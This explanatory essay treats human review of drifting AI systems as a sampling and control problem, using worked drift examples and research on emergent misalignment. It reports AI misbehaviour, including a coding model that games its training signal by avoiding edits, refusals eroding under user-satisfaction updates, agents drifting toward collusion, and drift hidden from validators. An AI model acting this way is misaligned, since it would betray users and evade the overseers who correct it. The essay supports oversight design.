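# How Often Humans Must Review a Drifting AI System: Review Frequency and Correction Delay as a Control Problem

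## Human review as a feedback loop

Some AI systems keep changing after release. They learn from their users, store notes for later sessions, or run on instructions that somebody edits every few weeks. An operator who approved such a system in January may be running a noticeably different one by March. The usual safeguard is periodic human review, in which people test the system, compare the results with the behaviour they approved, and correct it if it has moved too far. Whether this works depends a good deal on how often people review the system and how long a correction takes to arrive after a review. Engineers have long studied both questions in control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with keeping a changing system near a desired state.

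### The parts of the loop

A household thermostat is the standard example of a feedback loop. Someone sets a temperature, say 20°C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a switch turns the heater on if the reading is below 20. This is a feedback loop because the heat changes the room, and so changes the next reading. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it gives the same heat on a mild day as on a freezing one. The thermostat works regardless of why the room is cooling, since an open window and a cold night both lower the reading and turn the heater on.

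Reviewing an AI system involves the same parts. The changing system corresponds to the room, and its approved behaviour corresponds to the 20°C. Somebody has to record that behaviour in a form that allows comparison, such as the share of test questions on which the system broke its policy on the day of approval. The measurement is a fresh run of that test. The deviation (x) is the difference between the new result and the approved one, and the operator sets a limit on how large a deviation they will tolerate. A reviewer then decides whether to act. The correction may be retraining, a changed instruction, or a rollback to an earlier approved version.

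The company behind the code editor Cursor runs a loop of this kind on its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they retrain the model on the responses of real users and ship a new version as often as every five hours, after regression tests. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the training signal never penalised it for code it had not written. Its rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the team had not caught the change through monitoring and altered the training signal. Jackson and colleagues describe every part of the loop, but they do not give the time between the start of the decline and the repair, which is the figure that anyone setting a review schedule would most want.

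An ordinary thermostat reads the temperature so often that its user can treat the readings as continuous, but human reviewers measure an AI system only at separate moments. Control engineers call a loop with separate measurements "sampled". A thermostat that took one reading every six hours would leave the heater unchanged in between. If someone opened a window ten minutes after a reading, the room would cool for nearly six hours under a setting that suited a closed window. Similarly, if reviewers examine an assistant on 1 March and next on 1 April, their March decision, whether a correction or "no action needed", stays in force all month whether or not it still fits.

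The review interval (T) is the time from the start of one review to the start of the next. The correction latency (L) is the time from taking a review's measurements to when the correction works in the deployed system. L is minutes for a thermostat, but for an AI system it includes the time needed to score the answers, hold a meeting, and prepare, test and release a fix, while the system keeps changing.

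Rolling an assistant back to its approved version brings x to zero, but the drift starts again the same day if the assistant keeps learning from the same feedback. The Cursor team fixed the cause of the drift by changing the training signal. Reviewers often cannot find the cause, so a cautious schedule assumes that the drift resumes after every correction.

### Why an approval expires

Value drift is a gradual change, after approval, in what a system's behaviour favours or avoids. The definition concerns behaviour, so it applies whether or not the system has values as a person does. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the related term "disposition drift" for changes in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Kaplan lists ordinary causes: providers update models without renaming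 them, businesses train them further for special tasks, and some pipelines train a model on its own filtered outputs.

The deepest of these changes affect the weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, which refused to write malware when evaluators tested it. Users sometimes object to its refusals by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are. If CodeBot's updates follow user satisfaction, it becomes less likely to refuse over thousands of conversations, even though no one is attacking it. The evaluators' report then no longer accurately describes the model in use.

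How common this is depends on what one counts. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe memory features as already widely used and changing weights after deployment as still under research. Cursor's practice falls between a frozen model and one that learns in every conversation, since Cursor updates the weights in batches and tests each batch before release.

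Stored memories can change an AI system's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents (models that act through software tools) on the same tasks with no stored memories, neutral memories and biased memories, five times each. A rule-based check counted how many important settings in each tool call had changed for the worse. Neutral memories did little harm, but biased ones degraded every model's tool calls, even when they made up only a small fraction of what the agent retrieved. The researchers created the biased memories for the experiment, so the result shows that agents are susceptible but not how often such memories would build up in ordinary use.

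Instructions are the third thing that changes, and some agents now rewrite their own. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) covers several such methods, all of which leave the weights frozen. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. Meta-Harness edits the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the code that runs the agent. A reviewer who checked only the weights would miss the changes made by either method.

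How easily people can correct a change depends on where it occurs in the system. An operator can delete a bad memory or restore last month's instruction file. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares repairing a harmful pattern in the weights to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to do reliably, so in practice the operator retrains the model or rolls it back.

Firms that validate models for consequential decisions have model risk management rules, which include monitoring after approval. But that monitoring is designed to detect problems that arise when the world changes around a fixed model. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, points out that a model that updates its own weights breaks the assumption that the model is fixed, and calls the gap between the last formal validation and the model's current state the "Continuous Validation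 Gap". This gap grows wider the faster the model learns, and review has to close it repeatedly.

Nobody has shown that a system left to itself must drift somewhere bad. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the hypothesis that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even when people select those modifications with fixed but unreliable tests of alignment. They do not think it always holds. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn on the job, argues that the danger depends on the kind of update. The risks are much smaller if people can read the updates as text and the agent cannot move arbitrarily far from the version that passed its tests. The essay's worrying cases are unbounded, unreadable changes to weights, which it predicts will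 come from training data that no one chose with alignment in mind, agents that reflect on their goals and revise them, and goals that spread between copies through shared memory. These forecasts concern stronger agents than today's products, and the case for review does not depend on them, because Cursor's editing problem was enough to justify it.

An operator could avoid drift by freezing the system, but would lose the improvements that updates bring. In Cursor's comparison test, the retrained Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Gains of that size from a single round of changes are a strong reason to keep updating, so the operator still has to decide how closely to monitor the system.

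### An illustrative assistant and three kinds of drift

In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a customer-service assistant that its engineers update every day using user feedback. The retailer keeps a fixed set of test questions designed to make the assistant break company policy, such as by promising a forbidden refund. Nagaraj proposes a very similar "canonical reference set," made up of fixed inputs and the approved model's recorded outputs. The firm and its validator hold this set jointly.

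On the day of approval, the assistant breaches the policy on 1% of the test questions, and the retailer will tolerate at most 5%. The variable x is the increase in the breach rate since approval, in percentage points, so its limit is 4. There are three cases, which differ in how x changes when nobody intervenes.

In case A the assistant drifts by a steady 0.2 points a day, so x = 0.2t after t days. CodeBot's refusals might erode this way if each day's feedback pushed equally hard in the same direction.

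In case B, drift causes more drift. The assistant's deviation x starts at 0.25 points and doubles every 5 days, so after t days x = 0.25 × 2^(t/5). This could happen if customers who get forbidden refunds leave good ratings and those ratings train the next version, which then gives away more refunds and collects more good ratings.

In case C the drift has no overall direction. Each daily update moves the assistant a little, up or down at random, and the moves partly cancel. The standard deviation of x grows with the square root of time, as 0.4 × √t points, and x lies within one standard deviation of its mean about two times in three.

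| Day | Case A: x, steady drift | Case B: x, doubling drift | Case C: spread of x, random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Cases A and B both reach the limit on day 20, so they have the same escape time, which is the time the drift takes to carry the system from its approved state to the limit if nobody intervenes. On day 10 the test shows 2 points in case A and only 1 in case B, so case B looks milder even though both assistants have ten days left. Case B covers the second half of the distance in the last five days, and a reviewer who arrives on day 25 finds it at twice the limit.

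Case C has no date of arrival. On day 20 the spread is 1.8 points, well inside the limit, and it does not equal 4 points until day 100. But a spread describes what is typical, and an unlucky run can cross the limit much sooner, so a reviewer in case C can only choose how small a chance of that to accept. (The arithmetic simplifies a little. A breach rate cannot fall below zero, so the real wandering would stop at one point under the approved 1%.)

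### Where the idea came from

Engineers studied how often people need to check a changing system long before the question was applied to AI. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) examined how people monitor a panel of instruments when they can look at only one dial at a time. In their account, an observer's uncertainty about a dial starts to grow as soon as they look away, because the dial moves and they forget what they saw, and they look again once that uncertainty passes a threshold. To reconstruct a dial's whole movement, an ideal observer would have to look at least twice in each cycle of its fastest oscillation, a rule called the sampling theorem.

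Senders and colleagues conceded that most real observers don't track the exact value. They "check-read", which means they look only to see whether the value is above, below or within the acceptable limits. Such an observer looks again when the chance that the value has left the limits exceeds some threshold, which depends on how burdensome a look is and how harmful an excursion would be. Review of a drifting AI system is mostly check-reading. The retailer, for example, needs to know only whether x is still under 4 points. Senders and colleagues also suggested that the wait before the next look could depend on the last reading, but warned that they had not yet tested their more elaborate theory.

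In a feedback loop, someone must act on an instrument's readings as well as watch them. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) considers a supervisor who resets the controls at every sample, using the best information available, and gives a procedure for calculating how long to wait between samples. The procedure uses Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates, before a sample is taken, how much it is likely to improve the next decision. The supervisor can then weigh that gain against the trouble of sampling.

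People do not seem to find the right review interval by intuition. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, an experiment on the same kind of task, participants chose when to sample a randomly varying signal and what value to set in response. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared error of their settings. They departed from the best possible strategy in several consistent ways. A laboratory signal is very different from a drifting assistant, but the result is some reason to calculate a review interval before trusting anyone's sense of when to review.

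Htet Ko Ko Naing brought the question to AI in 2026 with the Sampling-Rate Hypothesis, in papers on the open repository Zenodo. Naing claims that runtime oversight, the monitoring of a system while it works, can contribute to safety only when people or software observe, interpret and intervene fast enough to keep pace with a forming hazard, and before the system commits to an action in the outside world. In a toy simulation of eight monitoring arrangements, more frequent sampling produced more successful safe stops, but a long delay could wipe out the benefit, and a poor warning signal caused too many false alarms. Naing presents the simulation as a check on the framework's consistency, and it can support little more than that because it isn't based on measurements from a deployed system. A review schedule works over days or weeks instead of within a single task, but it also depends on how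 fast the loop runs compared with the drift.

### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight mainly by timing, though writers on AI governance often use the terms interchangeably. They use "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, such as a programmed constraint or a person who must approve each action. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid future ones.

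Under these definitions, a monthly review that finds drift and orders retraining is oversight, even though a control theorist would call the whole arrangement a control loop. Manheim and Homewood argue that feedback that acts on a deployed system is either something its builders put in place beforehand or a later modification that follows from an oversight decision. So a rule the retailer's engineers install to roll the assistant back automatically whenever x passes 3 points is control, while a committee that reads the test results and asks for a fix is exercising oversight. The boundary can depend on what one counts as part of the system. A factory line with a human quality inspector can count as an automated process under oversight or as a single system that includes a person. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, provided that management documents it.

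A review schedule can keep x under the limit and still allow a good deal of harm. Suppose the retailer reviews the assistant in case A every ten days and each review immediately returns x to zero. The deviation then rises from 0 to 2 points between reviews. It stays well below the limit but averages 1 point, so for as long as this schedule continues, the assistant breaches policy on the test questions about twice as often, on average, as it did when the retailer approved it.

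Catching a breach late is acceptable in some cases. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which banks sometimes catch late but still in time to reverse the transaction. A wrongly promised refund is similar. But if the assistant tells a stranger a customer's home address, no later review can undo that. However often people review the system, the retailer needs something that blocks that answer before the assistant sends it.

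## Measuring the drift and how fast it moves

Anyone who sets a review interval needs to know how far the system has drifted since approval and how fast it is drifting. The distance depends on what they choose to measure. The speed is much harder to estimate, and an operator who waits for conclusive data will usually wait too long.

### Weights or behaviour

In a model that updates itself, the operator can measure drift as the distance between the current weights and the approved ones, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. This measure requires no test questions, but it is a poor guide to behaviour because a model's answers are very sensitive to some changes in its weights and barely affected by others.

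Nagaraj demonstrated this on a classifier with 24 weights that sorts inputs into three classes. Nagaraj moved the weights the same distance in two directions, one along which the training loss changes fastest and one at right angles to it. The first move changed the classifier's outputs 2.3 to 2.4 times as much as the second at all four distances tested. An alarm set on distance would have treated the two moves as equally serious. The ratio could be quite different in a large model. Some weight changes don't affect the outputs at all, because the classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its three class scores. A change that raises all three scores equally leaves the probabilities the same.

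An operator can reliably tell from the weights whether the model has changed at all. Nagaraj has the operator log a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes after even a tiny edit. To learn how much the change matters, the operator has to look at the model's outputs.

The deviation x is a measure of outputs, though a narrow one, since it counts only breaches of a policy that somebody wrote down. A broader measure uses the fact that a language model has no single fixed answer to a question. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one such set of probabilities has moved from another:

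D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Here P(y) is the probability that the approved version gives answer y, and Q(y) is the same probability for the current version. For each answer, the formula takes the logarithm of P(y)/Q(y), then averages these logarithms, weighting each by P(y). The result is zero if the two versions behave identically on the question and positive otherwise. Nagaraj adds up the results over the whole reference set.

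Suppose the approved assistant breaks the policy 1% of the time on a test question and the current one breaks it 5% of the time. If answers are sorted only by whether they break the policy, the KL divergence is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.025. Swapping the two versions gives 0.041, so anyone who quotes a KL divergence has to state which version came first.

KL divergences also do not add up the way distances do. Suppose the assistant goes from 1% to 5% in twenty equal daily steps, and the retailer compares each day's version with the previous day's. The twenty divergences sum to about 0.0016, roughly a fifteenth of the 0.025 between the first version and the last. For small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change, so many small steps add up to much less than one large one. The sum can also be too large. If the breach probability rises from 1% to 3% and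 falls back to 1%, the two steps add up to 0.022, although the assistant is back where it started. Nagaraj therefore treats the running sum as a record of how active a model has been, and warns that it puts no bound on how far the model has moved. A schedule that only compares each release with the one before it can miss a steady drift almost entirely, so the retailer should always include the approved version in the comparison.

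KL divergence rises with any change, good or bad, whether it's a warmer greeting or a forbidden refund, so it cannot serve as the limit. The retailer could keep the 4-point limit on x and have someone read the changed answers when KL divergence rises. Neither measure detects changes that appear only in answers to questions missing from the set.

### How the deviation moves between reviews

Once the retailer has a measure, it needs some idea of how x will move after reviewers leave. The table shows three patterns from the illustrative example and two others. In it, t is the number of days since the last correction and x₀ is the deviation remaining after that correction.

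| Drift model | Deviation after t days | Effect of waiting twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Steady push (case A) | x₀ + vt | The added deviation doubles |
| Random walk (case C) | x₀, with a spread of σ√t | The spread grows by a factor of 1.4 |
| Pull towards an equilibrium | m + (x₀ − m)e^(−kt), with a spread of at most σ/√(2k) | Little changes once x is near m |
| Self-reinforcing growth (case B) | x₀e^(at) | The growth factor is squared |
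| Sudden jump | x₀ until the jump, then x₀ + J | The chance of a jump roughly doubles, if it is small |

The drift rate v is 0.2 points a day in case A, and the daily spread σ is 0.4 points in case C. Real drift probably mixes several of these patterns. For example, an assistant could drift steadily in one direction with random movement on top.

The equilibrium model describes a system that is constantly pulled towards a level m at a rate k. Nagaraj uses a version in which the pull is towards the approved behaviour. Random updates keep moving the AI system away, so it settles at a small average distance from the approved state and never quite returns to it. In a simulation with 100 runs, half the average squared distance fell from 2.05 to 0.003 within 100 steps and then stopped falling, as the theory predicts.

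The pull could also be towards a level other than zero. Suppose the retailer's assistant has m = 3 points, k = 0.1 a day and σ = 0.4. After a rollback to zero, its drift averages 1.9 points by day 10 and 2.6 by day 20, and eventually varies around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The average never reaches the limit of 4 points, but the assistant spends about 13% of its time above it in the long run. If m were 6, the average would cross the limit on day 11. Evidence that drift levels off is therefore reassuring only if it does so well below the limit.

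Under self-reinforcing growth, the time before drift reaches the limit depends on the remainder, the drift left after the last correction. In case B, where the growth rate a is 0.139 a day, a remainder of 0.25 points takes 20 days to reach the limit and a remainder of 0.5 takes 15. A more thorough correction helps, but each halving of the remainder adds only five days.

A sudden jump gives no warning, because the readings before it look like those of a stable system. If jumps come at random about once in 100 days, a 20-day review interval has an 18% chance of containing at least one. A jump then goes unnoticed for ten days on average, and some of the harm may be impossible to undo by then.

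### Why early readings mislead

Cases A and B show how hard it is to tell these patterns apart early enough. Between day 10 and day 15 both assistants gain one point, from 2 to 3 in case A and from 1 to 2 in case B, so case B still looks healthier.

A reviewer who draws a straight line through the two readings gets the same slope for both cases, 0.2 points a day. For case A, the line correctly predicts 5 points on day 25. For case B, it predicts 4 points on day 25, so the reviewer expects the assistant to reach the limit that day, but the assistant is at 8 points by then.

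A reading from day 5 would help by showing that the gain doubles in case B and stays the same in case A. But the first two gains in case B differ by only half a point, which sampling error could hide if the test has too few questions. By the time the doubling is clear, most of the margin is gone.

### Why looking more often does not reveal the rate

It seems natural to respond by measuring more often. For the drift rate this does surprisingly little.

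Suppose the assistant has a steady push of v = 0.2 points a day plus random movement with a daily spread of σ = 0.4. After T days, the retailer can estimate v by dividing the total change in x by T. Averaging the changes between daily readings gives the same estimate, because each reading between the first and the last is added as the end of one day's change and subtracted as the start of the next. Hourly readings also give the same estimate, for the same reason.

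The random part of the total change has a standard deviation of σ√T. Dividing by T gives the standard error of the estimated rate, σ/√T, which does not depend on the number of readings.

| Days observed | Standard error of the rate | True rate of 0.2, in standard errors | Average deviation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.1 | 1 point |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.6 | 2 points |
| 20 | 0.09 | 2.2 | 4 points |
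| 80 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 16 points |

On day 20, when the deviation has on average reached the limit, the estimated drift rate is typically 2.2 standard errors from zero, barely enough by the usual convention to conclude that there is a drift at all. The 95% range for the rate runs from about 0.025 to 0.375 points a day, which corresponds to an escape time of 11 to 160 days. Reducing the standard error to 0.02, a tenth of the rate, would take 400 days.

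Frequent measurement still averages out the error of individual tests and gives a good estimate of σ. Twenty daily changes give σ to within about 16%, and 480 hourly changes give it to within about 3%. Nagaraj proposes logging a related quantity, the accumulated squared size of the random movements, and points out that it contains no information about the steady push. Nagaraj also tried to use a statistic of the fine-grained path to catch a firm that hides deliberate drift inside its training noise. This failed because the statistic measured how often the validator sampled.

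Observing several systems side by side adds information. If the retailer ran five assistants with the same push and independent random movement, the standard error after 20 days would be 0.04 instead of 0.09. Assistants that learn from the same customers probably don't move independently, though, so the gain would be smaller.

So the retailer has to set its schedule before it knows the drift rate, using an assumed upper bound. The bound could come from the fastest drift in earlier versions, or from an experiment in which engineers train a copy on the worst feedback they consider plausible. The retailer can also enforce a bound by refusing to release any daily update that raises x by more than, say, 0.4 points. Barring testing error, x would then take at least ten days to reach the limit.

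*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that keep rewriting their own stored memories. Lam and colleagues assume that each rewriting step adds an error of at most ε, so the error after T steps is at most T × ε. If the system checks its memory against an unaltered log every N steps, the error stays below about N × ε plus whatever the check leaves uncorrected. Both bounds depend on ε, which Lam and colleagues assume but do not measure.

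### Evidence where only the context changes

Much of the evidence on the speed and shape of drift concerns models whose weights stay fixed while only their context changes. The context is the text a model receives with each request, such as the conversation so far or a record of earlier results.

The best evidence for the equilibrium model comes from conversations. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave three open models a writing task with fixed constraints (three bullet points, a formal tone, 100 to 200 words) and then pushed them to break those constraints over eight turns. They also had models play customers with a set goal in simulated retail and airline conversations. At each turn they computed the KL divergence between the model's word predictions and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on task. The divergence fluctuated within a band and did not keep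 growing. To test whether it tends to return to an equilibrium, they fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next as a function of its current size. A downward slope means that large divergences tend to shrink, and the point where the line crosses zero is the estimated equilibrium. For LLaMA-3.1-8B this was 20.4, and it dropped to 17.6 when the researchers restated the user's goal at two fixed turns.

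This is weaker evidence for a restoring force than it looks. If the divergence were constant and only the readings were noisy, the fitted line would still slope downward, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. A pure random walk also tends to produce a downward slope in a series this short. The level of divergence also partly reflects how much a small open model differs from GPT-4.1 to begin with. The finding that eight or so turns did not produce runaway drift is solid enough, but it covers a conversation, not weeks of operation.

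*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which decline speeds up. Rath simulated 847 workflows in which teams of agents did office automation, financial analysis and compliance work, and scored their stability on an index built from 12 measures, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. It dropped by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate compounding drift but don't show that real agents drift this way.

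Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also reports a figure of about 1,000 interactions, calling it an order-of-magnitude estimate and attributing it to a simulated diffusion model by Lam and colleagues. But the paper by Lam and colleagues contains no diffusion model, simulation or such number. It proposes a framework for governing memory and a hypothesis, left for others to test, that ungoverned agents drift roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The 1,000 figure is not a sound basis for a review interval unless its real origin is found.

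Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, ran an experiment on drift that reinforces itself. Their agent solved maths problems by either calling a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 units from its reward, or reasoning unaided, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers added the agent's record on a growing number of easy problems, where the tool was mostly wasteful, to its prompt, then measured how often it used the tool on hard problems. A version of Qwen3-4B that they had trained to use the tool did so 57.3% of the time at the start and 17.2% after five rounds.

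Han and colleagues interpret this as a tipping point, after which the change reinforces itself, and they place the steepest fall for the Qwen3 models between rounds 2 and 3. Their figures fit that interpretation poorly. The trained model's tool use fell by 15.9 points in the first round, then by 8.9, 5.7, 4.5 and 5.1. Tool use in the other two versions of Qwen3-4B fell most between rounds 1 and 2. GPT-4.1-mini's dropped from 58.6% to 45.2% in two rounds and then stayed between 45% and 50%. A self-reinforcing change would produce larger and larger drops, but these mostly got smaller, which looks more like movement towards a new, worse level. However, five rounds are few, and tool use can't fall below zero, so any decline would have to slow at some point.

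Their second experiment is closer to case B. Eight agents chose over three rounds whether to collude, and collusion benefited them only if enough of them joined in. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion rose each round, even among agents trained to avoid it. When it took six or eight, early attempts failed, which discouraged further ones. The same agents could drift toward or away from collusion, depending on whether the first attempts succeeded. The retailer can check its own data for the equivalent, which is whether customers who receive a forbidden refund leave better ratings.

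Two further results are reasons not to apply a drift rate measured on one system to another. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, assigned agents a stance on a contested policy and had them debate it. In the five models that they also tested without debate, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. During debate, agents running on GPT-4.1 kept their opposing camps, while those running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned them. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) followed agents that traded with each other for a simulated year. The odds of a misaligned message fell by about 10% every 30 days, to roughly a quarter of their starting value after twelve months, although earlier evidence had suggested that such messages would become more common. The decline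 held within individual runs, so the early bankruptcy of badly behaved agents can't fully explain it.

### Evidence where the weights change

The weights of the retailer's assistant change every day, so experiments on fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model) are closer to its situation. Many of these experiments study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

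Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong or 75% of the code examples were insecure. Below those shares, misalignment scores could be exactly zero, but one internal feature, a pattern of activity the researchers associate with a "toxic persona", was already clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad. If the share of bad feedback in the retailer's data rises slowly, x could stay at zero for weeks while the model moves towards the point where x starts to rise.

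This qualifies the preference for behavioural measures, since an internal reading gave the earlier warning. But Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had compared the original model with models that were already misaligned. A retailer facing an unfamiliar kind of drift would not know which feature to watch, though a rise in a known bad feature would still be a good reason to bring a review forward.

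The change can also be fast. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% with 35 short training steps on secure code. Training on correct health advice reduced the broad misalignment nearly as well, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code, which a test for broad misalignment alone would have missed.

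Other work finds a more gradual process. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained several open models on different narrow datasets and compared misalignment with the training loss, which measures how well a model has learned its examples. In most cases, each halving of the loss added a roughly similar amount of misalignment. Changing the learning schedule made little difference. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then flattened, so misalignment over time would look like a burst followed by a plateau. They also trained models on real chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers made models more misaligned than the most upvoted ones, but both sets caused some misalignment, so filtering feedback by user approval may not be enough to prevent drift.

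Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Misalignment spiked soon after the risky data began. Safe data seemed to reverse it within about 40 examples and to protect the model against a second round of risky data. But they then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they evened out the lengths, the second round of risky data misaligned the model again. A quick recovery on the test is therefore weak evidence that a correction will last.

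They also checked a warning sign that earlier researchers had found, a sudden turn in the direction in which training moves the weights. The turn appeared around step 200 in the first phase but not in the later phases, and it did not consistently match the model's behaviour. As with the toy classifier, movement in the weights was a poor guide to what the model did.

The choice of questions also mattered. Rao and colleagues saw little change on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, because the misaligned model mostly went wrong on harmless questions. The retailer's test set contains only questions designed to provoke a breach, so it could miss a similar change. Adding ordinary customer questions would be an easy precaution. Part of the apparent suddenness may also come from the scoring. These experiments count an answer as misaligned only if its score falls below a fixed cutoff, so a smooth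 decline in scores can look abrupt when many answers cross the cutoff at about the same time.

None of these studies followed a deployed system that updated its weights for weeks, so they can't show whether case A, B or C fits the retailer. They support drift that starts fast and then slows more than they support steady acceleration, but a planner would be unwise to count on the slowing. The conversation experiments used fixed weights, so each new conversation starts from the same model. An assistant that retrains every day doesn't return to the same starting point unless someone restores the approved version.

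The experiments also measure time in turns, rounds or training steps, while review schedules use days. A day's update could easily contain more than 35 training steps, and a change over that many steps would look like a sudden jump if measured once a day or less often. Stating the upper bound per update instead of per day avoids some of this confusion. With a bound of 0.4 points per update and one update a day, the limit is at least ten days away. If the engineers start updating twice a day, that minimum falls to five days, even though the review schedule hasn't changed.

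## The longest safe interval when corrections are instant

If reviewers measure x exactly, their correction works the moment they finish, and the drift rate has a known upper bound, the retailer can calculate how long it may wait between reviews. Real reviews have sampling error and correction latency, which both shorten the safe interval, so the calculated interval is a maximum. The calculation also applies only to gradual drift, because a sudden jump of more than 4 points crosses the limit at once, however short the interval.

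### Why the sampling theorem does not settle it

The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem gives a minimum sampling rate. If a signal contains no frequency above B cycles a day, samples less than 1/(2B) days apart determine its value at all times. If the signal's fastest component repeats every 14 days, the samples need to be less than 7 days apart. Sampling exactly once a week isn't enough, because every sample could catch that component at its midpoint, making it look constant.

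The theorem is about reconstructing a signal, but the retailer only needs x to stay under 4 points. Either goal can require much more frequent reviews than the other. Suppose x swings smoothly from 0 to 10 points and back every 100 days. By the theorem, a sample every 49 days would be enough to reconstruct the swing. But x passes 4 points on day 22 and has reached 10 by the review on day 49. Now suppose instead that x only rises and falls by half a point every day. Reconstructing that movement would take more than two reviews a day, although x stays well below 4 points.

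The theorem's assumptions also don't fit the problem. It requires a signal with a highest frequency, which a steady rise, an exponential rise and a random walk all lack. It also reconstructs the signal at each moment from samples taken before and after that moment, while a reviewer has to decide using only past readings.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use the name "Nyquist condition" for a different requirement. They model an AI agent whose risk measures must stay within fixed limits, and one of their examples is a customer-facing assistant with a "policy deviation" much like x. They require that detecting a harmful drift and reacting to it together take less time than the drift needs to reach the limit. They calculate this escape time as the distance to the limit divided by the drift rate. This is the right condition for the retailer, but it has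 little to do with reconstructing a signal.

### Weekly cycles and weekly reviews

One part of sampling theory, aliasing, does apply here. When samples are too far apart, a fast cycle can look like a slow one or not show up at all.

Suppose weekend customers push harder for refunds and the daily updates follow their feedback, so the assistant's x moves in a weekly cycle, from 1 point every Wednesday to 4.8 points every Saturday and Sunday. A team that reviews every Wednesday measures x at 1 point each time and concludes that it isn't changing, while the assistant exceeds its limit every weekend. Reviewing every second or fourth Wednesday gives the same result.

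An eight-day interval produces a different error. Successive reviews fall on a Wednesday, a Thursday, a Friday and a Saturday, with readings of 1.0, 1.8, 3.4 and 4.8. Over these 24 days, the readings look much like the steady drift of case A. They then fall, and the full rise and fall takes eight weeks. A team that retrained the assistant after the fourth review would probably credit the retraining with the fall that followed.

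There is evidence that language models can have cycles like this. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for nearly three months, collecting 6,930 answers. The scores showed no significant trend, but regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance between time points and together moved the average score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weekly averages stayed almost flat while daily averages differed noticeably, so a team that compared only weekly averages would have thought the model was stable.

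Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers serve cheaper versions of a model when their servers are busy, but they did not test this. They studied one model on one problem, and their score measured physics ability instead of policy breaches. Still, the result shows that a model with frozen weights can behave differently on different days, so the retailer can't assume that a measurement from Wednesday will still be accurate on Saturday.

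Calendar schedules are common in guidance on oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives "weekly or monthly review" as an example for a clinical AI system, with extra reviews after incidents, sudden shifts in performance and system updates. The reviewers look at aggregated figures, such as alert rates and error patterns, which protects them from aliasing if the figures cover every day of the period.

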